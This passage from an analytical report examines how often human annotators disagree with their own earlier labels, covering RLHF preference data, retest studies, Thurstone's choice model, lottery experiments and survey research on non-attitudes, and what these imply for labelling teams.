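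A single unreliable annotator can also distort the comparison for a whole team. In a subset of about 70,000 tweets with emojis, self-agreement (0.544) was lower than agreement between annotators (0.597), which gives an impossible share of 113%. Many of the repeated tweets were in Spanish, but the Spanish tweets had little effect on agreement between annotators. Without them, self-agreement was 0.720, agreement between annotators was 0.598, and the share fell to a plausible 70%.

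### Annotators who learn between rounds

A rater can also give a different label because she has learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at teenagers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

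Self-agreement averaged 0.44 on a version of alpha that gives partial credit when two sets of labels overlap. Agreement between annotators was 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second, so the instability share is about 82%. Psychologists and communication experts were more consistent (0.51) than the teachers, parents and teenagers (0.39), but they also agreed more with each other, so their instability share was only slightly lower, at about 80% compared with 85% for the non-experts.

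The annotators applied almost the same number of technique labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but used "Liking" 25% less often and "Labeling" 46% more often in the second. They kept only 41% of their original "Liking" labels, compared with 75% for "Door-in-the-face" (making an excessive request first so that a smaller one seems reasonable). Random wavering alone wouldn't produce such one-sided changes, so the 82% reflects a change of standards as well as instability.

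Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence. The annotators became faster and more confident, and the experts among them also wrote more about intentions and consequences. But if they had been learning a common standard, they should have agreed more with each other in the second round. The experts' agreement rose only from 0.38 to 0.41, and the non-experts' didn't rise.

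The researchers also gave the AI model DeepSeek-V3.2 either first-round or second-round labels as examples. With 30 examples, its answers matched the annotators' labels on the other dialogues slightly better when the examples came from the second round (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). This does not necessarily mean the second-round labels were better. The same people had labelled the other dialogues after the first round and a question-and-answer session, so the second-round labels could match better because the annotators' habits had changed by then.

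In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, including texts on which their first scores had differed by more than 50 points. The correlation between the two annotators' scores rose from 0.09 to 0.68, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores.

The more likely explanation for this combination here is that both annotators came to use the scale in a similar way, rather than the errors or changed values it suggests in the grid. A team that saw only the low self-agreement might conclude that the annotators could not improve further, even though they had just improved a great deal.

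### How far the rate depends on the task

Self-agreement can be much higher when the categories are familiar. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024), an annotator sorted news articles into 17 topics, such as sport and politics. The annotator later relabelled 339 of them with the same instructions and without seeing the earlier labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 for self-agreement and 0.73 for agreement with a second annotator.

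The instability share is still about 75%, if the second annotator was as consistent as the first. The raters already agree well, so this share is not discouraging, and a shared standard could raise agreement by only about 0.07. Agreement also varied widely by topic. Including comparisons with the AI model GPT-4o, it was above 0.90 for sport and weather but averaged only 0.43 for "economy, business and finance", so a task with high overall agreement can still contain a category that needs attention.

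GPT-4o also labelled the 339 articles twice and had a self-agreement of 0.93. Its agreement with the two people was 0.69 and 0.75, about the same as their agreement with each other. The instability share of its disagreement with the first annotator is only about 44%, so more than half of that disagreement comes from a consistent difference in how the two apply the topics.

Rates can also differ between two parts of one task. The expert in the study by Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". Over three readings, self-agreement had a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, depending on the myth, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The person, texts and intervals were the same for both, so they can't explain the gap. The expert was also familiar with the categories, having invented them.

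In two of the myths, a later reading often went through much the same functions but started them one step earlier or later, so many of the changed labels weren't complete reinterpretations. This happened 30 times in *Inanna's Descent*, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, and it comes from one reader, so other readers may not share it. It still matters when counting changes, because an exact comparison of labels treats a function that starts slightly late the same as a new interpretation of the passage.

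## What is known about preference labels for AI assistants

Several developers have published how often their raters agree with each other about assistant responses, with rates ranging from just under 60% to the high 70s. Hardly anyone has published how often raters agree with their own earlier judgments. The direct evidence is one retest, in which ten people judged 75 pairs again, and one analysis of items that people happened to score twice.

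### The first published rates

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers read two summaries of the same text and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how sure they were. They agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data and 73% in the evaluations. The researchers had written the instructions, but they agreed with each other no more often, on 73% (±4 points) of comparisons between summaries from a single model.

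Knowing the instructions thoroughly didn't produce high agreement. The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement, because they listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance but gave no firm rules for trading them off. Two researchers could consistently disagree about how to weigh accuracy against brevity, or one researcher could weigh them differently from day to day.

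The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. The last figure may overstate how much disagreement discussion can resolve, because two people will give the same label whether one pointed out a mistake the other had missed or one simply gave way. A better test of the discussions would be whether the researchers then agreed more often on new pairs without talking.

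OpenAI also checked for drift in labelers' preferences. Most batches included some comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones, and labelers chose each kind at a roughly constant rate. This check would show if the group came to favour one kind of summary. It can't detect ordinary reversals, because equal numbers of flips in each direction leave the rate unchanged.

Two years later, OpenAI reported similar rates for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time, although its members had not taken the screening test that the first group had to pass. Perhaps they had more similar tastes, or perhaps each of them was more consistent, but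 it is impossible to tell which without having labelers judge the same items more than once.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 samples. People often misquote this figure as the rate at which crowdworkers agree with each other. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 68%. The researchers also suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

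There are good reasons to expect low agreement between crowdworkers and researchers here. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" means. The crowdworkers were also choosing between replies in conversations they had started, so they knew what they wanted, while a researcher had only the transcript. But Anthropic had already removed the comparisons in which a crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference, which should have raised agreement by removing many near-ties.

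In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Not having to weigh helpfulness against safety could have made each person more consistent, brought different people's judgments closer together, or both.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

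Agreement hasn't clearly risen since. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, such as documents, slides and spreadsheets, without knowing which came from an AI model. They agreed 71% of the time, despite their expertise and the average of 109 minutes they spent grading a task the first time they saw it. When other experts looked at tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings.

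Three people rated replies for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in AI models. Two pairs of raters agreed on 61.2% and 62.6% of comparisons, and the third pair agreed on 49.1%, with a kappa of −0.02. The paper attributes the low agreement to "genuine disagreement on preference among humans" and notes that the two raters who agreed least also differed most in age, sex and history of anxiety. That explanation is possible, but two people choosing at random would also have a kappa of about zero. With only three pairs, the least similar pair could easily have agreed least by chance.

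In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare AI-made PowerPoint versions of scientific figures. This task is further from chat, but it has the same form, with two outputs for one request and a choice of A, B or a tie. More than one annotator judged 154 of the pairs, and they agreed on 59.1% of them (95% interval about 51% to 67%).

The tie option makes the 59.1% agreement in *ReFigBench* look worse than it is. Annotators called a tie in 30% of all judgments. If they chose A and B equally often otherwise, chance agreement is 0.30² + 2 × 0.35² = 33.5%, not 50%. Assuming that the 59.1% counts two ties as a match, kappa is about 0.38, which corresponds to 69% agreement on forced choices. So these annotators may have agreed about as well as the crowdworkers who judged helpfulness alone, whose raw agreement was ten points higher.

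Ties also affect Fan and colleagues' comparison of people with an AI judge. When judgments that the person called a tie are excluded, the judge matched an individual annotator's choice 72% of the time, more often than two annotators matched each other. With ties included, the judge matched people only 51% to 53% of the time, below the 59.1% agreement between annotators.

### A retest after three days

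*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, contains the most direct evidence on reversals. The study tested whether people like answers that draw on stored personal information. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history. For each query, a model wrote one response with access to nine stored facts about the participant and one without. From each participant's 100 pairs, an AI model then selected the 15 in which the facts had made the most difference. Participants were told to judge only which response they would prefer to receive, so they had no common standard to apply or misread.

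Ten of the participants returned after three days and judged pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Preferred the same response again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

A change from "much better" to "slightly better" for the same response counts as agreement. All 75 pairs began with a preference, so any repeat judged "about the same" counts as a failure. The 24 failures therefore include both reversals and ties, which the published results don't separate. In the main data, participants called a tie in 18% of judgments. If they did so equally often on the repeats, 13 or 14 of the failures would be ties and 10 or 11 would be reversals, a reversal rate of about 14%. Ties are probably rarer among pairs for which a person has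 already stated a preference, so the reversal rate is likely between 14% and 32%.

The 15-point gap has an interval from about −7 to 37 points, so the retest alone can't establish that strong preferences are more stable. It would make sense if they were, because a pair that someone labels "much better" should be further from a near-tie. The researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, which left 291 of 673 preferences. That may have been sensible, but 29 repeats are weak evidence for discarding more than half of the data.

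The sample was small, and choices may have been easier to repeat because the pairs were selected for large differences and the gap was only three days. Participants could therefore fail to repeat their choices more often on ordinary pairs after a longer interval. The study also can't be used to calculate an instability share, because each participant judged answers to their own questions that used their own memories, and no second rater judged the same pairs.

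### Near-duplicates in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

| Dataset | What people scored | Near-duplicate pairs | Differed by 15+ points | Median annotator's rate |
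|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | AI responses | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | How harmful a prompt is | 673 | 240 (36%) | 36.7% |

Many of the items compared weren't the same, so neither percentage is a rate of self-disagreement. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 71 pairs, the rater may have given different scores because one response was better.

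The problem is larger in PluriHarms. Its 673 pairs of scores come from 100 people and seven pairs of prompts. The researchers consider one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs, so a careful rater could score those prompts 15 points apart. On the three pairs that ask for the same thing in different words, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. This figure is more useful, although it measures sensitivity to wording as well as instability over time.

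To isolate real repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. These 44 can't be used to calculate a rate of inconsistent scoring, because the original list excluded every pair with similar scores, so the number of identical repeats that people scored consistently is missing. The rate would be 44% if there were 56 such repeats, and about 10% if there were 400. The researchers instead sorted the 44 pairs by the likely reason the score changed.

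The matching also doesn't cover the earlier part of the conversation. One of the 44 is a reply agreeing to change the subject, which the same person scored 90 once and 59 another time. If the two conversations had run into different problems, the reply could have been more welcome in one than in the other.

The last column of the table shows the median of the annotators' individual shares of inconsistent pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues calculated by weighting people equally, however many near-duplicates they scored. In PRISM the median is 56.4%, almost three times the overall rate of 20%. Both figures can be right only if the less consistent half of the annotators scored a minority of the pairs. At least 56.4% of that half's pairs were inconsistent, and there were only 136 inconsistent pairs in total, so that half scored at most 136 / 0.564 = 241 of the 683 pairs. Individual rates are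 also very rough because each person scored so few pairs. Someone with two pairs, for example, can only have a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. The median describes a typical annotator on these data, but it isn't the chance that a typical label would change.

The 20% figure for PRISM is hard to reconcile with the average difference of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report across all near-duplicate pairs. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining 20% would have to differ by at least 59 on average, but the 44 exact repeats differ by an average of 35. Either the other inconsistent pairs differed by much more, or one of the published figures covers a different set of pairs. The 20% figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

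### From scores to choices

Even with a reliable rate of changed scores, we couldn't directly infer how often raters reverse their preferences. Suppose Marta scores two responses 70 and 50 in March, then 85 and 65 in April. Both scores rose by 15 points, but she still prefers the first response. If she instead scores them 60 and 58 in March, then 58 and 61 in April, her preference reverses even though neither score moves by more than three points.

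A rough model shows how strongly the rate of reversals depends on the gap between the responses. In this model, each score varies from one viewing to the next with a normally distributed error, independent of the error in the other response's score. If 20% of repeated scores differ from the first by 15 points or more, the error has a standard deviation of about 8 points.

| Usual gap between the two scores | Reversal rate |
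|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 45% |
| 10 points | 32% |
| 20 points | 8% |

The same instability in scores could therefore produce almost any reversal rate up to 50%. Real preferences may be more stable than the table implies, because a rater's mood can raise or lower both scores together. PluriHarms scores can't be converted to a reversal rate, because people rated the harmfulness of single prompts and didn't compare two responses.

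### How wide the instability share could be

No published preference dataset seems to report both self-agreement and cross-rater agreement on the same pairs of assistant responses. Two studies from 2026 come close. Qiu and colleagues report both, but for similarity ratings. *RobotEQ 3.0* reports both for judgments about what a household robot should do, but uses a different measure for each. It compares different participants with an F-score, which ignores actions that neither chose, and compares one participant's two answers with a simple match rate, which counts actions chosen neither time as agreement. The match rate will usually be higher for that reason alone, so the two scores can't be combined in a ratio.

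Estimating the instability share for assistant data therefore requires assuming a self-agreement rate. The table gives estimates made this way for 63% agreement between raters, as in Anthropic's sample, and for 73%, as in OpenAI's summarization work.

| Assumed self-agreement | Share at 63% agreement | Share at 73% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 19% |
| 90% | 27% | 37% |
| 85% | 41% | 56% |
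| 80% | 54% | 74% |
| 75% | 68% | 93% |
| 70% | 81% | Not possible |

The last cell is empty because its value would put disagreement between raters below the floor. For the same reason, the 68% from the memory retest can't apply to OpenAI's labelers if they agreed with each other on 73% of the same kind of pairs. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the retest involved different people and a different task, and counted moves to a tie as failures. But the mismatch is a reason to be wary of using that 68% to fill the gap in another dataset.

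Anthropic's 63% agreement figure compares crowdworkers with researchers, so the assumed repeat rate has to cover both groups. If researchers repeated 90% of their choices and crowdworkers 70%, the average would be 80%, and reversals would account for 54% of the disagreement. Differences between the two groups would account for the rest, and a team could reduce them by training crowdworkers to apply the researchers' standard. Those differences wouldn't measure how much crowdworkers differ from one another.

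The possible gain from a shared standard varies widely across the table. If raters agree with each other 63% of the time and with themselves 90% of the time, adopting one could raise agreement between raters by as much as 27 points, even if nobody became more consistent. The most it could add falls to seven points if self-agreement is 70%. The published agreement rates fit both cases equally well. Results from other tasks don't narrow the range much, since the shares for the 2008 translation tasks alone ran from 40% to 73%.

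A small check would narrow this uncertainty considerably. If the team stuck at 70% agreement collected the 340 repeats described earlier, and its raters repeated 85% of their choices, the instability share would be 50%. The 95% interval would run from about 39% to 64%, treating the 70% as exact and the repeats as independent. The team would then know that differences between raters account for a substantial part of its disagreement, which it cannot currently learn from any published figure for assistant data.

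## Why raters reverse their own choices

A team that knows its reversal rate still has to find out what causes the reversals, because a rule that prevents some will do nothing about others. For about a century, psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied people who change their answers, mostly using lotteries and survey questions. They disagree about why this happens.

### Near-ties

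The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the standard model in 1927. In this model, a rater has no fixed score for a response. Each time she reads it she forms a fresh impression, which varies around a stable average, and she picks whichever response impresses her more at that moment. If her impressions of A and B vary independently with a standard deviation of s points, and A's average is g points higher, then

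P(A preferred to B) = Φ(g / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With p for this probability, the reversal rate is 2p(1 − p), as before.

Suppose Joel's impressions vary with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. If A is 5 points better on average, he picks it on 64% of viewings and reverses his choice 46% of the time. If A is 25 points better, he picks it on 96% of viewings and reverses only 7% of the time. So he can read carefully, understand the guidelines and still reverse almost half his choices on close pairs. (The earlier conversion of unstable PRISM scores into reversal rates used the same model.)

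Reversals of this kind should go in both directions and be most common when the two options are nearly equal. They should also be more common after slow decisions, because people take longer to choose between nearly equal options, as Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*

Lotteries are a good test of the model because people have no guidelines to misread and there is usually no right answer. In one question from these experiments, people choose between a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 or 90 tokens and a safer one that pays between 32 and 56. The risky lottery pays slightly more on average, but a cautious person could reasonably prefer the safer one.

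Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people 100 such questions on two occasions. They assumed that each judgment contains a random error with the same spread on every question, which implies that people reverse close choices more often. Hey (1999), in *Comparing Theories*, contrasts this with the assumption that people make mistakes at the same rate however easy the question is.

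Later experiments showed each question three or four times and often reported the share of people who switched at least once. That share grows with the number of viewings, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with a reversal rate. With three viewings, anyone who switches gives one answer twice and the other once, so two of the three possible pairs of answers differ. The reversal rate is therefore two thirds of the reported share.

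| Experiment | Questions | Switched at least once | Reversal rate between two viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agranov and Ortoleva, three viewings | Four hard ones | 39–51% per question | 26–34% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, four viewings | The same four | 50.5% | 25–34% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, four viewings | Two easy ones | 1.5% | About 1% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, four viewings | All 37 | 18.8% | 10.3% |
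| Spicer and colleagues, four viewings | 47 | Not reported | 19.3% |

The rows come from Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), work by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, and Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn's *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (2024). People reversed about 30% of their choices on hard questions and almost none on easy ones, so slips that occur at the same rate on every question can't explain the reversals.

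Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people switched between two lotteries steadily more often as the values they placed on them got closer. Agranov and Ortoleva had doubted that closeness explained switching, because the difference in average payout predicted little once they accounted for whether a question was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues pointed out that the average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens in all the hard questions and by at least 15 in all the easy ones, so accounting for difficulty largely accounted for closeness too. They added 30 questions of intermediate difficulty and used separate choices to estimate how much each person valued the lotteries. Closeness explained only about 5% of the variation in consistency. Four viewings give only a rough measure of a person's consistency on one question, which would lower that figure, but other causes may also contribute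 to switching.

### Inattention

Carelessness, by contrast, raises the reversal rate much more on obvious pairs than on close ones. Suppose a rater skips the reading on 10% of viewings and picks a side at random. On a pair where she would otherwise always choose A, her probability of choosing A falls to 95% and her reversal rate rises from zero to 9.5%. On a near-tie where she would otherwise choose A 60% of the time, her reversal rate rises only from 48.0% to 48.4%.

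Judging by their answers to easy questions, people in the lottery experiments were rarely careless. Participants in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' study hardly ever reversed an easy choice, and they knew that their pay would depend on one of their choices. Spicer and colleagues dropped 11 of their 166 participants for picking the clearly better gamble in fewer than 10 of 12 checks. The remaining 155 still reversed 19.3% of their other choices. Crowd workers who label AI responses have less reason to concentrate, so a team can't assume that inattention is as rare among its own raters.

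In their analysis of AI feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it isn't random noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful than the other half did.

The 13-point gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale averages about 50. If careful people score most of these prompts well above 50, carelessness alone would make the inconsistent group look more permissive. People who score nearly everything close to 100 also have little room to contradict themselves.

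### Drift and response order

Drift, which in Thurstone's model is a change in the average impression, can start quickly. In an experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people went through the same gambles four times in one session, and their choices matched less often the further apart two rounds were. Fading memory of earlier answers could also produce this pattern.

With practice, people choosing between gambles became more consistent, but they didn't choose the gamble with the higher average payout more often. They relied more on simple rules. Raters whose self-agreement rises during a project could likewise have settled on a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response, though their team would probably take the rise as a sign of better labels.

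The experiment also tested whether the preceding questions affected a choice. People were no more consistent when two rounds had the same question order than when the order differed, so order doesn't seem to matter, at least for lotteries.

The order of the options within a question can strongly affect which one people choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by describing differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

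In Thurstone's model, a rater who favours one side adds a few points to whichever response appears there. If Joel gives the left-hand response 5 extra points, the effect depends on the gap between the two responses' scores.

| Gap between the responses | Reversal rate, same order | Reversal rate, swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 43% | 50% |
| 25 points | 8.9% | 9.3% |

A team that swaps the order only on obvious pairs would conclude that its raters don't favour either side.

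### Deliberate mixing

People may also switch on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva had 80 students answer lottery questions three times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. 90% of the students switched on at least one question. The researchers then told the students they would repeat questions, and asked seven of them three times in a row. Even so, 71% of the students switched at least once, and their reversal rate on the hard questions was between 22% and 32%.

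A fresh impression is unlikely to explain a reversal when the same question comes back within seconds. On hard questions, the students took a median of seven seconds the first time and two seconds on the repeats, which is about as long as it takes to move the mouse and click. At least once, 29% of the students paid a small fee to have a computer toss a coin for them. Of those who switched when a question was repeated several times in a row, 79% later said they had done it deliberately, usually to spread their risk.

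Follow-up experiments on other topics found the same behaviour. In each, people answered one question three times in a row. The share who switched was 34% for choices between payments now and later, and 42% for choices about dividing money between themselves and others.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people mix their answers when the chance to do so is obvious, but doubt that mixing explains switching when repeats are spaced out. After 103 students had answered each question four times, the researchers let them choose a mixture directly, such as a 75% chance of one lottery and a 25% chance of the other. The students chose a mixture in 945 cases. If they had been trying to mix all along, their four earlier choices should have resembled that mixture, but the proportions matched in only 15% of cases.

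An exact match is a strict standard, because four tosses of a fair coin give two heads only 37.5% of the time. Even so, if the students had picked lotteries at random in their chosen proportions, they would have matched those proportions in about 40% of cases. They would also have picked the same lottery all four times in about 25% of cases, but they actually did so in 61%.

Few of the reversals probably come from raters deliberately varying their choices when the check is unannounced and days pass between viewings. Raters also lack the usual motive for doing so, since they gain nothing if the response they chose turns out well. A rater who has to choose between two equally good responses might still alternate between left and right to be fair.

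### Answers without an opinion

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether people who change their survey answers have opinions at all. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on several issues, people's earlier answers bore little relation to their later ones. He concluded that many of them had no attitude to report. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this work to AI feedback, say such people answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

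Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people had stable attitudes but interpreted the same question differently each time because its wording was vague.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about better instructions. In Thurstone's model, a rater with no attitude has a gap of zero between the options, while a rater with a stable attitude who answers a vague question has a nonzero gap with a lot of variation around it. The table shows what happens to the reversal rate in each case if clearer wording reduces the standard deviation of each impression from 10 points to 2.

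| | Vague wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude (gap of 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Stable attitude (gap of 5 points) | 46% | 7% |

When a question is vaguely worded, it is almost impossible to tell whether Converse's or Achen's explanation is right. Clarifying the question would remove most of the reversals if Achen is right, but none if Converse is.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) tried another approach and averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same issue. The averages were much more stable than the single answers. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so this is what Achen's explanation predicts. If one answer has a correlation of 0.3 with the same person's later answer, an average of ten equally good questions should have a correlation of

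(10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

If nobody had an attitude, the average would be as unstable as the single answers.

This is good evidence that people have stable leanings on broad issues. But someone can have a general leaning without a settled view on any particular question. Marta might show a stable taste for brevity, choosing the shorter response on 65% of pairs in both March and June, and still reverse many of her individual choices. A team can look for such tastes in its existing repeats by comparing how often each rater favoured a given feature in each round.

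Showing raters the same pair four times can also help show whether reversals are concentrated on some pairs or spread across all of them. Suppose a team always makes the same choice on half of the pairs and chooses at random on the other half. Its reversal rate would be 25%, the same as if raters chose the same response about 85% of the time on every pair. Three viewings can't distinguish these cases, because all three answers would agree on 62.5% of pairs in both. With four viewings, the answers would split evenly on 19% of pairs in the first case and 9% in the second.

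In the lottery data from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, even splits made up 5.4% of the results. They would have made up 1.6% if every choice had been equally unstable, and 7.7% if about a fifth of the choices had been coin tosses and the rest fixed. The observed figure lies between these extremes, which fits Thurstone's view that some choices are close and others aren't.

Unlike a pollster, who can't tell people what to think about taxes, a labelling team can write guidelines that give a rater with no opinion a rule to follow. Low self-agreement could therefore rise, even if Converse is right. The label would then record the team's standard, which is a problem only if the team wanted to learn what the rater likes.

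### Preferences built on the spot

People with only a weak opinion often form a preference when someone asks for it. They weigh whatever comes to mind, which varies from day to day. In the wool jumper example, Joel might notice the length of the answer on Monday and the warning about hot water on Thursday.

Reversals caused by a change in the rater's focus should occur mostly on pairs where each response is better in a different way. Raters can reverse their choices just as often on nearly identical responses, but a change of focus is unlikely to be the reason because the responses differ so little.

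The way a question is asked can also change which considerations come to mind. One PluriHarms annotator gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control system, but 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. In a related finding that economists call preference reversal, people choose one option over another but then give the rejected option a higher score or price. A repeated-item check should therefore use the same type of question both times, since a choice that contradicts an earlier score may not be a reversal.

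Ghafouri and colleagues distinguished four kinds of unstable answer. They applied the scheme to the 44 exact repeats in PRISM whose scores clearly differed.

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude, with no preference behind the answer | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference, built on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
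| Measurement artifact, caused by a fault in the task or its execution | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference that hasn't settled | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The categories are useful because they call for different treatment. A rater might see the neutral reply about Kanye as balanced one day and evasive the next, and a rule about neutrality could settle that. A rule probably wouldn't help much with the greeting.

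But the counts are poor evidence of how common each cause is. The researchers classified an inconsistency as a non-attitude rather than a constructed preference if the content offered no basis for a preference, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from the definition. The score changes barely distinguish the two groups, averaging 36.5 and 33.1 points. The greeting's three scores also make three pairs, so one person may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

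The annotator who scored the greeting may also have had an opinion. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a perfectly good reply to "Hello", but it's hard to know what score out of 100 that deserves. The annotator would probably have consistently preferred it to a rude reply, but a comparison with another polite greeting would have been a near-tie.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that no consistency check can detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when other raters take it to mean reassuring.

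### How well raters know their own choices

An experiment by Wu gives reason to doubt raters' explanations of why they changed an answer. Fifty people on the platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses from Anthropic's public preference data. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a response and asked why the person had chosen it. Six of these pages showed the response the person had chosen. The other four showed the rejected response, under a heading that said the person had selected it.

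The 50 participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of them never reported one. Language models then sorted the participants' written reasons, with manual checks.

| What the written reason referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The response the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

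Some of the 91% had not been fooled. In about a third of cases, people gave reasons that matched their real choice, so they may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Nine people described the swaps in the final questionnaire although they had reported none at the time. Complaints about the quality of the displayed response also didn't count as noticing a swap. In 21% of cases, people praised something found only in the response they had rejected, which is the clearest sign that they accepted the false choice.

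The 91% is not a reversal rate, because nobody judged a pair twice. Wu leaves repeated judgments to future research. The page showed only one response, so a person with a firm preference could miss the swap and still make the same choice a week later. The number is also too high for an ordinary reversal rate, since even a rater who tossed a coin would reverse only about half her choices.

The experiment does show that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they didn't make. A team that reads its raters' explanations to find out why labels changed should therefore treat them as clues rather than proof. The same caution applies to the students who told Agranov and Ortoleva that they had mixed their answers deliberately, although their quick responses and the coin tosses they paid for support that explanation.

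Showing people a false record of their choice can also change their later choices. Wu cites research in which people who accepted a face they had rejected as the one they had chosen tended to favour it afterwards. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2012) discusses such changes for faces, risky choices and political opinions. If labelling software showed a rater the wrong response as her earlier choice, it could cause her to reverse her preference.

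### Traces and tests

More than one cause can affect the same pair, and some causes leave similar traces. The tests work best on a random half of the repeats, with the other half as a control.

| Cause | Trace in repeated labels | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Reversals in both directions on close pairs, often after slow decisions | Compare reversal rates for strong and weak preferences; offer a tie |
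| Inattention | Reversals on obvious pairs, often after very short reading times | Repeat some obvious pairs |
| Drift of standards | Reversals mostly in one direction, more of them after longer intervals | Count each direction; compare two intervals |
| Response order | More reversals after a swap, mainly on close pairs | Swap the order |
| No opinion | Reversals near 50% that clearer wording doesn't reduce | Reword the question; offer "no preference" |
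| Preference built on the spot | Reversals where each response is better in a different way | Tell raters which quality comes first |
| Deliberate mixing | Switching even when the same pair comes back at once | Announce a few repeats and show them in a row |

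## What clearer instructions and a different task can change

New guidelines can make individual raters more consistent, as well as settle differences between raters. A reversal rate measured once is therefore not a permanent limit on agreement.

Telling raters how to weigh the qualities of two responses doesn't help when the responses are nearly tied and there is nothing to weigh, or when a rater has no opinion. In the invented dataset, near-ties account for 14.4 of the 24.2 points of self-disagreement, or about 60%.

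But a rule can make a rater who wavers between two criteria more consistent. Suppose Joel judges by brevity on half of his viewings and by completeness on the other half. When one response is shorter and the other more complete, he reverses his choice 50% of the time. If a rule puts brevity first and he remembers it on 80% of viewings, he picks the shorter response on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of viewings, and his reversal rate falls to 18%. If a fifth of all pairs involve this conflict, his overall reversal rate drops by about six points.

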